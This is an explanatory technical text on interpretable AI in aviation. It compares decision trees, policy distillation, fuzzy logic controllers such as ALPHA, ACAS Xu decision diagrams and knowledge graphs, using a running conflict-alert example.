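Additive models become hard to break into meaningful parts when they have many related inputs. In *A Decision Support System for Safer Airplane Landings*, Midtfjord, De Bin and Huseby (2021) predict slippery runways from 151 variables. An additive model of the same data would need up to 151 curves and could have 11,325 terms for pairs of variables. The variables include the runway temperature now and at five earlier times. Because these temperatures rise and fall together, training can shift an effect from one temperature's curve to another's with little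 change in the predictions, so each curve means little on its own.

A simple procedure can also be too long to follow. Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, trained an XGBoost model to predict take-off delays using 500 trees, each up to seven questions deep. Checking one prediction by hand could take 3,500 easy comparisons, so the model is a black box in practice even though it consists entirely of decision trees.

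### The same tree as a system and as a surrogate

The conflict-alert tree matches the network on the five listed cases but may not match it elsewhere. If two aircraft will pass 5.2 miles apart in 2 minutes, the tree gives no alert because the distance is above 5 miles. The network may well give one, though only running it would confirm this. A straight line between its scores at 4 and 6 miles, with 3 minutes to go, gives 0.61 at 5.2 miles, and the score would probably be higher with only 2 minutes to go.

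If the tree is the alerting tool itself, the network's output doesn't matter. The controller gets no alert, and the engineer has to decide whether that is safe. Trainee controllers in the UK learn to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). A predicted pass at 5.2 miles meets that standard, but a small error in the prediction could mean the aircraft pass too close. If the engineer wants more margin and changes the 5 in the tree to a 6, they can see exactly which alerts will change.

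If the tree is a surrogate, the network still produces the alerts, so a controller who has learned the tree's rule might get an alert that the rule excludes. Changing the 5 to a 6 would change the explanation but not the tool. Engineers therefore have to test a surrogate against the network, but they need real traffic to test a tree that produces the alerts itself. Both tests have to cover the region where people will rely on the tree.

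### Distilling a network's policy into a tree

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule that gives an action for each situation. Engineers can train a tree to copy a network's policy, a process called *distillation*. Fitting the tree to records of the network at work often fails, because a small mistake by the tree can take the aircraft into a situation the network never encountered, which the records don't cover.

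*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses an established remedy called DAgger:

1. Run the network, record each situation and action, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Look up what the network would have done in those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, fit a new tree, and repeat.

A related method, VIPER, also weights situations by how much reward depends on the choice of action, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes. For the route-planning agent in the previous section, a wrong turn at the edge of the no-fly zone would count much more than one in open airspace. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) goes further and builds the tree to earn as much reward as possible, even where that means disagreeing with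 the network. This makes sense if the tree will replace the network, but it makes the tree a worse explanation of the network.

Distillation also loses detail when the actions are continuous. Each leaf of an ordinary tree holds one fixed action, so if a drone's network commands 13 degrees of bank and the matching leaf holds 10, the tree is off by 3 degrees. A drone controlled by the tree may therefore move in jumps where the network would have flown it smoothly. Engineers can prove properties of the tree much more easily than those of the network, but the proofs apply to the aircraft only if the tree is controlling it.

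A larger tree does not always match the network more closely. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distilled a network that balances a pole on a cart into trees two to nine levels deep, using 148,452 recorded actions. The error generally fell as the trees grew to eight levels, but for ordinary trees the proportion of actions that matched the network's across a grid of possible situations stayed almost constant. *LIMEtree* (2020), which fits surrogate trees to an image classifier, reached perfect fidelity by removing the limit on depth. Without that limit, a tree can grow a leaf for every data point, in which case it only lists the classifier's answers.

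Developers can also train a decision tree without using a neural network. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, train the tree directly on rewards and report results competitive with those of trees that copy networks. Such a tree can't misrepresent a network because it doesn't copy one, but finding a good small tree is a hard search problem.

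### An air traffic agent built from controllers' strategies

Engineers can also write the rules with the people who do the job. Hawk, one of the agents that Carvell and colleagues tested, uses a decision tree based on interviews with experts. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious design, Agent Mallard, which simulates the consequences of each rule before using it.

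Mallard is for airspace with fixed, satellite-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. Two aircraft in lanes on opposite sides of a route are 7 miles apart. Each should stay within 1 mile of its lane, so at least 5 miles should remain between them. The lanes limit sideways manoeuvres to a few choices, whereas a controller could otherwise pick any heading.

Every few seconds, Mallard simulates the next hour of traffic in a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the airspace. It varies the wind and the pilots' response times, and checks what would happen if radio contact failed for 15 minutes. It then takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the aircraft's vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed, which gives 36 classes. Each class has its own ranked list of strategies. The general library, in order of priority, is:

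| Priority | Strategy |
|---|---|
| 1 | For aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, move both to offset lanes |
| 2 | One aircraft descends |
| 3 | One aircraft climbs, if the lower level is not available |
| 4 | The aircraft move apart sideways, exchange levels and rejoin their routes |
| 5 | The aircraft match speeds and one follows the other |
| 6 | Further variants |

Mallard applies the highest-ranked strategy to the part of the plan that caused the conflict, then simulates all the traffic again. If a conflict remains, it tries to resolve it. It can apply up to three strategies in sequence before it has to go back and try a different one. It accepts the first plan with no conflicts. If it finds no such plan, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller, which Kent and colleagues count as a failure.

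The agent keeps a history that controllers can replay. For each conflict, the history shows the class, the chosen strategy and the resulting changes to the plan. Every instruction has a stated trigger, such as "resume the route when lateral separation exceeds 5 miles". The history is mainly for training and review. During live work, controllers would see only the planned paths, the instructions awaiting approval and any conflict alerts.

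A controller can understand each strategy and follow the search, but cannot work out Mallard's choice by hand, because it depends on the digital twin. To find out why the agent rejected a descent, a controller would need to see the simulated traffic that ruled it out. The written procedure still makes some weaknesses easy to find. For example, the limit of three, as published, applies to all the conflicts in the sector together, so four unrelated conflicts would trigger the fallback unless one manoeuvre resolved two of them. Kent and colleagues chose the limit during testing and say it can be raised.

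UK controllers and instructors who walked through example scenarios said that Mallard's logic broadly resembled their own, which supports the claim that controllers can understand it. In early tests on a few simple scenarios, Mallard resolved conflicts in the simulator without creating new ones. Kent and colleagues have not yet published any performance figures, and they still have to measure how often Mallard keeps aircraft separated in realistic traffic and how quickly it finds a plan.

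### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use readable models for such decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that a separate explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which. Even an explanation that produces the same outputs as the model may reach them from different inputs.

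This argument is strongest against surrogates. It is weaker against a counterfactual such as "There would have been no alert at 6 miles", which explains the conflict alert incompletely but is exactly true of the network.

Rudin also points out that people have to combine a model's output with information that is not among its inputs. For example, a controller may know that one pilot is not answering the radio. If the alert comes from a two-question tree, the controller can see that it does not account for this and add some margin. It is harder to tell whether the score from a black box with hundreds of inputs already reflects the problem. If something goes wrong with a black box that is paired with an explanation model, engineers have two models to investigate.

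Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, and criticises a DARPA chart that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose because the chart wasn't based on data. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 factors into account, but a list of three rules using age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from reading the models and correcting the data.

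Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A limited dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. An accurate, readable model is therefore likely in many fields, but not guaranteed for any particular task.

Finding the simple model can take a lot of computing. Rudin states the problem as choosing the model *f*, from a family such as decision trees, that minimises

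$$\frac{\text{number of training errors}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where *n* is the number of training cases and λ is the rise in the error rate that the developer would accept to remove one leaf. For the conflict alert, a tree that asks only about distance has two leaves and wrongly gives an alert at (4, 12), so its total is 0.20 + 2λ. Adding the question about time removes the error and brings the total to 3λ. The extra question is worth having whenever λ is below 0.20. Five cases are easy to check, but the number of possible trees grows so fast that standard methods choose one question at a time and may end up with a much larger tree than necessary.

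### Accuracy on aviation tasks

Rudin's examples come from medicine, criminal justice, finance and energy. Aviation researchers have compared readable models with black boxes on several tasks, but few of the comparisons test the claim fairly.

Midtfjord and colleagues used records of 200,508 winter landings at Oslo, of which 5,163 were slippery. Their XGBoost model detected 92% of the slippery landings and correctly classified 85% of the others as not slippery. They compared it with two readable models already in use at Norwegian airports. One adds up points for factors such as the type and depth of contamination and the temperature, and it detected 76% of the slippery landings. The other is a set of weather rules. Its snow rule, for example, requires snow or sleet within the past four hours, high humidity and temperatures near or below freezing. The rules correctly classified only 60% of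 the non-slippery landings.

The differences are large, but experts wrote both readable models by hand, while XGBoost learned from the Oslo landings. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of a complex model with the benefit of local data. A better test would be to train a small tree or an additive model on the same 151 variables. XGBoost also looks less impressive as a warning system, because its figures imply about 29,000 false alarms and about 4,750 correct warnings. Some of those false alarms may have been right, because a pilot who brakes gently on ice leaves no evidence that the runway was slippery.

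Ahmed and colleagues found that a readable model predicted take-off delays more accurately than XGBoost. Using EUROCONTROL data, the readable model averaged the three most similar cases, with importance weights taken from their XGBoost model. On the 67,495 most accurately predicted cases, its average error was 0.52 minutes, compared with 2.72 for XGBoost. However, they trained XGBoost on May to August and tested it on days in September and October, whereas they tested the case-based model by leaving out one record at a time. The records are messages about flights, so the most similar case could be another message about the same departure, which may account for much of the advantage.

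*Pilot selection in the era of Virtual reality* (2025) tries to distinguish expert pilots from novices. A decision tree using five measurements, including time spent looking at the altitude indicator, was 88.9% accurate, and the best black box was 93.3% accurate on the same data. This small loss of accuracy is similar to the one Li and colleagues found when diagnosing faults in a fuel system.

Readable models have had mixed results in predicting engine life. *Forecasting remaining useful life* (2019) found that recurrent neural networks, which process readings in sequence, outperformed traditional models on simulated turbofan data, and that a partly readable network did 25% better than the best traditional model. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) reported a typical error of 11.51 cycles across all fault types, using a tree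 of fuzzy rules. The tree has far fewer parameters than the models it was compared with, but an engineer could not take in all 411 of its rules at once.

Collision avoidance is unusual because the correct advice has already been worked out. ACAS Xu, the system for unmanned aircraft, looks up its advice in five large tables, each covering nearly 90 million situations. The tables need too much memory for many small aircraft, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate them. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) tested five of the 45 networks and compared them with binary decision diagrams, which reproduce the tables exactly. A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree in which identical branches are merged.

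| Form of the advice | Memory for each table | Agreement with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | Exact |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 92–99% where no action is needed, 57–70% where a manoeuvre is needed |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | Exact |

The networks are least accurate where the advice matters most, although the figures don't distinguish between advising a weak left turn instead of a strong one and advising a turn the wrong way. The diagram avoids these errors, but it works for only one intruder at a time because it leaves out the scores that ACAS Xu uses when there are several.

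An engineer can check these diagrams but could hardly read them, because one has about 480,000 nodes and the program for all five has 1.5 million lines. Many of the questions concern single binary digits in a coded distance or angle, which would mean nothing to a pilot. Still, because the diagrams are exact, Boniol and colleagues could test ten safety properties on the complete logic. Four properties failed for at least one table, including properties that earlier researchers had proved for some of the networks. In each case the diagram gave a specific encounter that broke the property, and the original table gave the same advice for that encounter. Engineers now have to decide whether the tables or the properties are wrong.

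These results don't settle whether small readable models are always good enough for aviation tasks based on tables of measurements, or whether some of those tasks need black boxes. Rudin proposes that regulators could ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well, or at least require its developer to report how accurate a readable model would be. The reporting requirement suits aviation better for now, because it would produce the missing comparisons.

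### Camera images

Rudin's case is weaker for images. A tree can test whether two aircraft will pass within 5 miles of each other, but testing the brightness of one pixel doesn't help an engineer tell whether the picture contains a helicopter. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision and that readability is much harder to define there.

Rudin describes an alternative called a *prototype network*. During training, the network selects parts of the training images as typical examples of each class, such as the head or throat of a particular kind of sparrow. It classifies a new image by measuring how closely its parts resemble these prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities. Because this sum determines the output, an engineer who looks at the prototypes sees part of the actual calculation. Rudin reports that, on tasks such as identifying birds, these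 networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

For the detector that misclassified a traffic cone as a helicopter, a prototype network might show the cone next to the cone-like part of an R66, which would give engineers a specific error to investigate. But a neural network still computes the similarity, and engineers cannot read why two patches score as similar, so prototype networks are only partly white boxes. Their success with photographs of birds is also weak evidence that they could detect a distant aircraft a few pixels wide.

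## Fuzzy logic controllers and classifiers

The conflict-alert tree raises an alert for a predicted pass at 4.9 miles but not for one at 5.1 miles, although an air traffic controller would see little difference between them. Fuzzy logic avoids this sharp cutoff by letting a miss distance be "close" to any degree between 0 and 1. The rules still read like ordinary language, and engineers often call fuzzy systems explainable for that reason alone. For example, *Genetic Fuzzy System-based Control for Final Approach of Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2026) counts them as explainable AI because if-then rules describe their decisions.

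### From two measurements to one output

A fuzzy system starts with *membership functions*, curves that turn a measurement into a degree of truth. For the conflict alert, let "close" be fully true up to 3 miles and fall in a straight line to 0 at 7 miles. Let "soon" be fully true up to 2 minutes and fall in the same way to 0 at 7 minutes. For the case (4, 3), "close" is then true to degree (7 − 4)/4 = 0.75 and "soon" to degree (7 − 3)/5 = 0.8.

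The system next applies its rules to these degrees. Two are enough here:

- If close and soon, alert.
- If not close or not soon, no alert.

Fuzzy logic commonly computes "and" as the minimum of the degrees, "or" as the maximum, and "not" as 1 minus the degree. The first rule therefore fires at 0.75, the smaller of 0.75 and 0.8, and the second fires at 0.25, the larger of 0.25 and 0.2.

The last step, *defuzzification*, combines the rules into one number. In a Takagi-Sugeno system each rule *r* has a number or a formula *f*ᵣ as its conclusion, and the output is an average weighted by the firing strengths βᵣ:

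$$y = \frac{\sum_r \beta_r f_r}{\sum_r \beta_r}$$

If "alert" is 1 and "no alert" is 0, the output is (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0)/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.5. In the other common design, a Mamdani system, each conclusion is a fuzzy term such as "high risk". *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) associates Mamdani systems with readability and Takagi-Sugeno systems with precision.

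| Miss distance, time | Close | Soon | Fuzzy output | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles, 12 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 miles, 12 minutes | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 miles, 3 minutes | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 6 miles, 3 minutes | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 4 miles, 3 minutes | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The fuzzy system agrees with the network on all five alerts. Its output exceeds 0.5 only when both membership degrees do, which happens below 5 miles and below 4.5 minutes. As an alarm, it is therefore equivalent to an ordinary decision tree with two questions. Unlike the tree, it also gives a graded score, which shows that (6, 3) came closer to an alert than (10, 3).

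The wording of a fuzzy rule does not fully determine how the system behaves, because "and" can be calculated in different ways. *Integrating Fuzzy Logic into Deep Symbolic Regression* (Gerdes and Acar, 2024), which applies fuzzy logic to card fraud, lists several formulas, one of which multiplies the degrees. Two aircraft that will pass 4.6 miles apart in 3 minutes might count as "close" to degree 0.6 and "soon" to degree 0.8. Taking the minimum of these degrees gives 0.6, which triggers an alert, while multiplying them gives 0.48, which does not, even though an air traffic controller would read the same rule in both cases.

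### From fired rules to a sentence

The software can explain an output by stating the rule that fired most strongly, with the measurements added: "Alert: the aircraft will pass close together (4 miles) and soon (in 3 minutes)." At 6 miles and 3 minutes, the second rule fires at 0.75 because the aircraft are mostly "not close", so the explanation becomes "No alert: the aircraft will not pass close together (6 miles)."

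Unlike a surrogate, these rules produce the output as well as explain it. In *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems*, which proposes a mission planner for drone swarms, Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) of the German Aerospace Center see this as a major advantage. One of their example rules postpones a task when the risk is high and the task's priority is low, and the operator would see that as the reason. The explanatory sentence is still incomplete, because at (4, 3) it omits the rule that fired at 0.25 against an alert. Such an omission matters little with two rules but more with fifty.

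### How systems learn rules, and why the rules multiply

Experts can write the rules and draw the curves, but their choices may perform poorly. Alternatively, developers can sort recorded cases into clusters, make a rule for each cluster and fit the rules' conclusions to the data. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, then adjusts the curves. ANFIS (adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system) is a well-known method of this type.

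A *genetic algorithm* needs only a way to score whole systems. It creates a population of candidates with different curves and rules, tests them, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats. This suits control tasks, where engineers can measure how a flight turned out but may not know the right command at every moment. *Fuzzy-Based Control Method for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection with Minimal Fuel Consumption* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to set the parameters of a controller for an inspecting spacecraft.

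The number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes the search harder and the rule set harder to read. If every input has *k* categories and every combination needs a rule, *n* inputs need *k*ⁿ rules. With three categories each, two inputs need 9 rules, five need 243 and ten need 59,049.

Engineers can limit this growth by splitting the decision among small fuzzy systems that feed into one another. Henry, Tsai and Cohen (2026), in *Optimal Take-off under Fuzzy Clearances*, use such a tree to decide when a drone taking off should recalculate its path around another aircraft or a flock of birds. There are two types of object, three sizes, three distances and four closing speeds, so a single rule base would need 72 rules to cover every combination. Their three smaller systems need only 25:

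| Inputs | Output | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Type and size of object | Radius to keep clear | 4 |
| Distance and closing speed | Urgency | 12 |
| Radius and urgency | Whether to recalculate | 9 |

In exchange, the tree cannot distinguish some combinations of inputs. The last system receives only a radius and an urgency, so it cannot treat a bird differently from an aircraft if both values are the same.

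### ALPHA in simulated air combat

ALPHA applies the same idea to a much larger problem. It is a *genetic fuzzy tree*, a tree of fuzzy systems trained together by genetic search or a similar method. The company Psibernetix built it with the US Air Force Research Laboratory to command simulated fighters against pilots in training. Ernest, Cohen and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*. ALPHA uses more than 150 inputs, and even with only two categories per input, a single rule base would need about 10⁴⁵ rules. ALPHA therefore has separate branches for tactics, firing, evasion, situation awareness and defensiveness.

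The defensiveness branch rates the danger that a single threat poses to a single aircraft, from 0 to 100%. One fuzzy system estimates the threat's effective range from the distance between the two aircraft and their altitudes. A second combines that range with the threat's bearing and rate of turn to produce the rating. The rating determines when an aircraft fires defensively and which aircraft evade a missile whose target is unknown. An engineer investigating why an aircraft turned away could look up its rating and trace the rules that produced it.

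A learning program called EVE trains all the branches together by running many versions of ALPHA through simulated missions. These versions first fought the laboratory's older controller and later fought fixed versions of ALPHA. EVE's scoring penalises danger to ALPHA's own aircraft as well as losses, so a narrow escape scores lower than a safe win.

In the mission that Ernest and colleagues analyse, ALPHA controls four aircraft against two that have longer-range missiles, more missiles each and support from an airborne radar. Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and air-combat instructor, took control of ALPHA's opponents. He easily beat the older controller but never scored a kill against the mature version of ALPHA, which shot him down every time. *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016), from the US defence information centre DSIAC, reports that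 ALPHA needed no more computing power than a $35 Raspberry Pi provides.

The wins show that a fuzzy system can perform well on a complicated task, but they are hard to generalise from. Ernest and colleagues don't report how many engagements there were, and they leave formal results for later publications. Lee helped to develop ALPHA's tactics and is one of the paper's six authors. ALPHA usually had more aircraft than its opponents, which was meant to offset its weaker missiles and sensors. The results also concern only how well ALPHA fights, not whether Lee could have used its rules to predict its next move or an engineer could have used them to find a fault.

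### Rules for a drone's route changes

Fuzzy rules can also describe a system that someone else has built. Keneni, Kaur and colleagues (2019) combine ANFIS with subtractive clustering in *Evolving Rule-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. Cantero and colleagues list the use of fuzzy rules to explain how drones adjust their routes in adverse conditions as one of the main uses of explainable AI in aviation.

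Subtractive clustering picks the recorded case with the most close neighbours as the centre of a cluster, gives less weight to the cases around it, and then picks the next centre. Each centre becomes a rule, so the number of rules depends on how many distinct situations the data contains, which avoids the exponential growth. However, each rule gets its own curves, so ten rules can contain ten slightly different versions of "close".

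A fuzzy system that engineers fit to records of a drone's decisions is a surrogate model. They can test its fidelity by measuring its *imitation error*, the difference between its outputs and the drone's. A low average error can be misleading. If a drone keeps to its planned route 95% of the time, a model that never predicts a change is right 95% of the time but explains none of the changes. Even a low error on the changes would not show that an operator understood the model's rules.

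### Proving what a fuzzy controller will do

Ernest and colleagues argue that fuzzy controllers are also well suited to formal verification, proving that a system always has a stated property. They translate ALPHA's rules into first-order logic, representing degrees of truth as bounded numbers. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles logic and arithmetic together, then searches for an input that violates the property. If no such input exists, the property holds for all inputs, including untested ones.

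Suppose the conflict alert must warn of every pass under 5 miles that is less than 5 minutes away, as the one-line rule in the first section did. A solver would find a counterexample such as a pass at 4 miles in 4.8 minutes, where "soon" is true only to degree 0.44 and there is no alert. If an engineer moves the end of "soon" from 7 minutes to 8, its degree at 5 minutes rises to 0.5 and the alert meets the requirement. Reading the two rules would not reveal this fault, because it lies in the curve that defines "soon".

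This search stays simple when the fuzzy system uses minimums and membership functions made of straight lines. Bell-shaped membership functions contain exponentials, which are harder for solvers to handle. When fuzzy systems are connected in a tree, engineers also have to check them together, because each system can meet its own requirements while the combination does something unwanted.

Ernest and colleagues describe the method but don't report any property that ALPHA satisfied or violated. They can also convert a fuzzy controller into a hybrid model, which represents both switching between rules and continuous change within them. Such models have helped analysts demonstrate stability. For ALPHA, Ernest and colleagues are more interested in how sensitive the output is to each input.

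A system can be verified even if people cannot read it. Boniol and colleagues checked ACAS Xu decision diagrams that were far too large to read. A fuzzy controller may be easier to verify because it is small or uses simple arithmetic, but not because its rules contain words like "close", which the solver does not use.

### Clear rules, unexpected behaviour

Engineers can check the take-off system's rules, and find errors in them, by reading them carefully. One rule keeps the drone 5,556 metres (3 nautical miles) from any other aircraft, a figure that an engineer can trace to its source because Henry and colleagues take it from EASA's separation rules. Another rule covers objects at medium distance that are closing slowly, and sets their urgency at half the distance plus 2. Within that rule, a more distant object counts as more urgent, which looks like a mistake.

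A different fault, found by Henry and colleagues, is that the system's output does not rise steadily, so a more serious threat can sometimes produce a weaker response. The nine rules for recalculating the path do not explain this, because a larger radius or greater urgency never changes their answer from yes to no. The problem must therefore come from the membership functions or from the way the system combines them. These functions are only a starting point, and Henry and colleagues plan to optimise them.

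The fuzzy system also had no effect on the simulated drone's path. A separate program calculated the path and was supposed to add a penalty for passing too close to an obstacle, but the penalty stayed at zero in every run. The path remained the same even when the obstacles moved. Henry and colleagues attribute the fault to an incompatibility between two software packages and plan to test that explanation with older versions. An operator could have read a clear reason for avoiding a flock of birds while the drone continued on its original course.

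### Classifying descents into Doha

In a continuous descent, an aircraft comes down with its engines near idle and hardly levels off, which saves fuel and reduces noise. For *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (2025), Noroozi, Sethunge and colleagues collected data on 1,094 arrivals at Doha. They rated a flight "low" if fewer than 30% of its route segments met the standard for a continuous descent.

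They first trained CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, on 29 features. Using SHAP, they identified the three most influential: average descent rate, number of segments and average change of heading. They then defined three fuzzy categories for each and derived a rule from each training flight. Removing duplicates left 14 rules.

| Model | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 29 | 92.2% |
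| CatBoost | 3 | 90.8% |
| Fuzzy rules | 3 | 90.5% |

The fuzzy rules lose very little accuracy, but the task may be easier than it looks because the rating is a percentage of a flight's segments and the number of segments is one of the three inputs. All three inputs describe the whole arrival, so the results don't show how well the rules would work as advice during a descent, which is one of the uses Noroozi and colleagues suggest.

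The classifier also makes little use of fuzzy logic, because it puts each measurement in the category with the highest degree of membership and then discards the degrees. "Few" segments therefore means fewer than 238. The 14 rules reduce to one: the rating is low unless the flight has few segments and either a descent rate above "low" or a path that is not "straight". This is an ordinary white-box rule, and it is easier to read than the original 14. The categories allow 27 combinations, so 13 have no rule, including a steep descent with many segments.

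Noroozi and colleagues say that aviation operators can easily understand the rules, but they measured how well the rules classify flights and did not test operators' understanding.

### Are fuzzy systems readable by nature?

Training can change what a word means without changing the rule that contains it. Suppose genetic search widens "close" so that membership falls to 0 at 15 miles instead of 7, because that catches more conflicts. A 9-mile pass now counts as "close" to degree 0.5. The rule is still "if close and soon, alert", but few controllers would call 9 miles close. Özcan and colleagues recognise this danger in their drone planner, which would use reinforcement learning to adjust the curves and the rule weights. They would limit those adjustments and keep the structure of the rules fixed, but they accept that the system could still become less intuitive.

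Khaled and colleagues measured a related problem, which is that training can leave neighbouring categories almost identical. They scaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and compared neighbouring curves by their centres μ and widths σ:

$$D = \sqrt{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2 + (\sigma_i - \sigma_j)^2}$$

Khaled and colleagues aimed for a distance of 0.4 to 0.5 between the curves that represent labels such as "low" and "medium". On nine datasets, the distance in ordinary ANFIS models with five rules was only 0.08 to 0.16, so two labels could describe nearly the same curve. They then alternated training steps that reduce error with steps that move the curves apart, which raised the distance to about 0.50. The share of variation that the model explained fell slightly for a power plant's output, from 0.94 to 0.92, but more for the noise of an aerofoil, from 0.56 to 0.43.

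Even a score of 0.50 does not guarantee meaningful categories. Five centres between 0 and 1 can be at most 0.25 apart on average, so much of the distance must come from differences in width. A narrow curve and a wide one with the same centre can count as distinct, even though "low" and "medium" would be poor labels for them.

Overlapping rules make a short explanation less faithful. If every measurement falls partly into two categories, two inputs can activate four rules, and ten inputs can activate 1,024. The output averages these rules, so a sentence based on the strongest one may describe only a small part of the calculation. If the categories are defined by bell-shaped curves, which never reach zero, every rule contributes to the output.

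Adding rules makes both problems worse. With 50 rules, Khaled and colleagues could not keep the categories distinct without leaving gaps between them or losing their meaning. The fuzzy tree for engine life in the previous section has 411 rules. Splitting a large rule base into smaller ones shortens each list of rules, but the values passed between the smaller rule bases also need a clear meaning. EVE tunes ALPHA to win missions, which does not by itself keep ALPHA's "effective range" close to what a pilot would understand by the term. *Comparative of Genetic Fuzzy regression techniques for aeroacoustic phenomenons* (2025) found that chains of small fuzzy systems were hard to train and had limited explainability, while a single large rule base was accurate but needed a lot of computation.

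People also disagree about what words mean when nobody has tuned them. *A Review of Current Explainable Artificial Intelligence Forms* (2024) points out that each person interprets terms such as "cold" and "windy" differently. An air traffic controller who separates aircraft by 3 miles may have a different idea of "close" from one who separates them by 5. Showing the measurement next to the word, as in "close (4 miles)", reduces this confusion.

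A fuzzy system with a few rules, fixed curves and visible numbers is probably about as readable as a small decision tree, but this judgement is based on its design, not on tests with users. Özcan and colleagues plan to test whether drone operators of varying experience understand a change of plan better when it comes from the fuzzy system than from ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding a small decision tree to the comparison would show whether the fuzzy categories themselves help or whether any short set of rules would do as well.

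## Knowledge graphs

A fuzzy rule can label a 4-mile pass "close", but it does not show which separation standard applies to the two aircraft or where that standard comes from. A knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked entities, can hold this information and record the source of each fact.

### From stored facts to a conclusion

Knowledge graphs commonly store each fact as a *triple* of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Flight 101, follows, Route North). An *ontology* defines the classes of entity, the relations that may join them and any constraints. If the ontology requires "follows" to join a flight to a route, software can reject a triple in which a flight follows an airport.

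A query is a pattern with gaps, such as "find every flight that follows a route passing through Point K". The software returns whatever fills the gaps. An inference rule adds a new fact whenever certain other facts are present. In both cases the software can list the triples it used, and that list serves as the explanation.

### A graph for the conflict alert

Here is a small invented graph for the alert at 4 miles and 3 minutes. Carvell and colleagues report the 5-mile minimum for trainee controllers in the UK.

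| Entity | Relation | Entity or value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 101 | follows | Route North | Flight plan |
| Flight 202 | follows | Route East | Flight plan |
| Route North | passes through | Point K | Airspace data |
| Route East | passes through | Point K | Airspace data |
| Point K | lies in | Sector 7 | Airspace data |
| Sector 7 | applies | Rule R1 | Controllers' manual |
| Rule R1 | requires | 5 miles | Controllers' manual |
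| Encounter E | involves | Flight 101 | Trajectory predictor |
| Encounter E | involves | Flight 202 | Trajectory predictor |
| Encounter E | has miss distance | 4 miles | Trajectory predictor |
| Encounter E | has time remaining | 3 minutes | Trajectory predictor |

A triple has room for only two entities, so the encounter needs an entity of its own to keep its flights, distance and time together. The inference rule for an encounter *e* is

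$$\text{alert}(e) \leftarrow d(e) < s(e) \ \text{and}\ t(e) < 5$$

where *d* is the miss distance, *t* is the time remaining in minutes and *s* is the separation that applies where the two routes cross. To find *s*, the software follows the links from the flights to their routes, the crossing point, the sector and the rule. A controller could read the result as: "Flights 101 and 202 are on routes that cross in Sector 7, where Rule R1 requires 5 miles. They will pass 4 miles apart in 3 minutes."

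This explanation contains context that the network never receives. If Sector 7 applied a 3-mile rule instead, the inference rule would give no alert, but the network would still score the encounter at 0.85. An engineer could also add the aircraft's altitudes, so that the rule ignores two flights with enough vertical separation.

The graph does not explain why the network produced 0.85, because the same chain of facts would justify the alert at a score of 0.51 or 0.99. If the network gave an alert at 5.2 miles, the graph would not justify it, because the aircraft would meet the minimum. Whether the chain is a faithful explanation therefore depends on what the graph does in the finished system.

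### When the graph makes the decision

If the inference rule itself raises the alert, the explanation is faithful because the chain of facts is the calculation that produced the alert, as with a decision tree.

Explaining why a program gave no alert is harder than explaining why it gave one. Many reasoning programs, including those written in the logic language Prolog, treat a statement as false if they cannot prove it. If someone forgets to record that Route East passes through Point K, the program finds no crossing and gives no alert. "No rule applied" would be a faithful explanation, but the controller would not learn from it that a fact was missing.

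AISA, a European research project on en-route air traffic control, combined a knowledge graph with machine learning. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic management research partnership, the system builds its graph from standard aeronautical data formats and applies rules with a reasoning engine. Three machine-learning modules handle uncertain matters such as future trajectories and conflicts. In describing how the project built the graph, Schrefl, Neumayr and colleagues say that users can add their own knowledge to existing sources.

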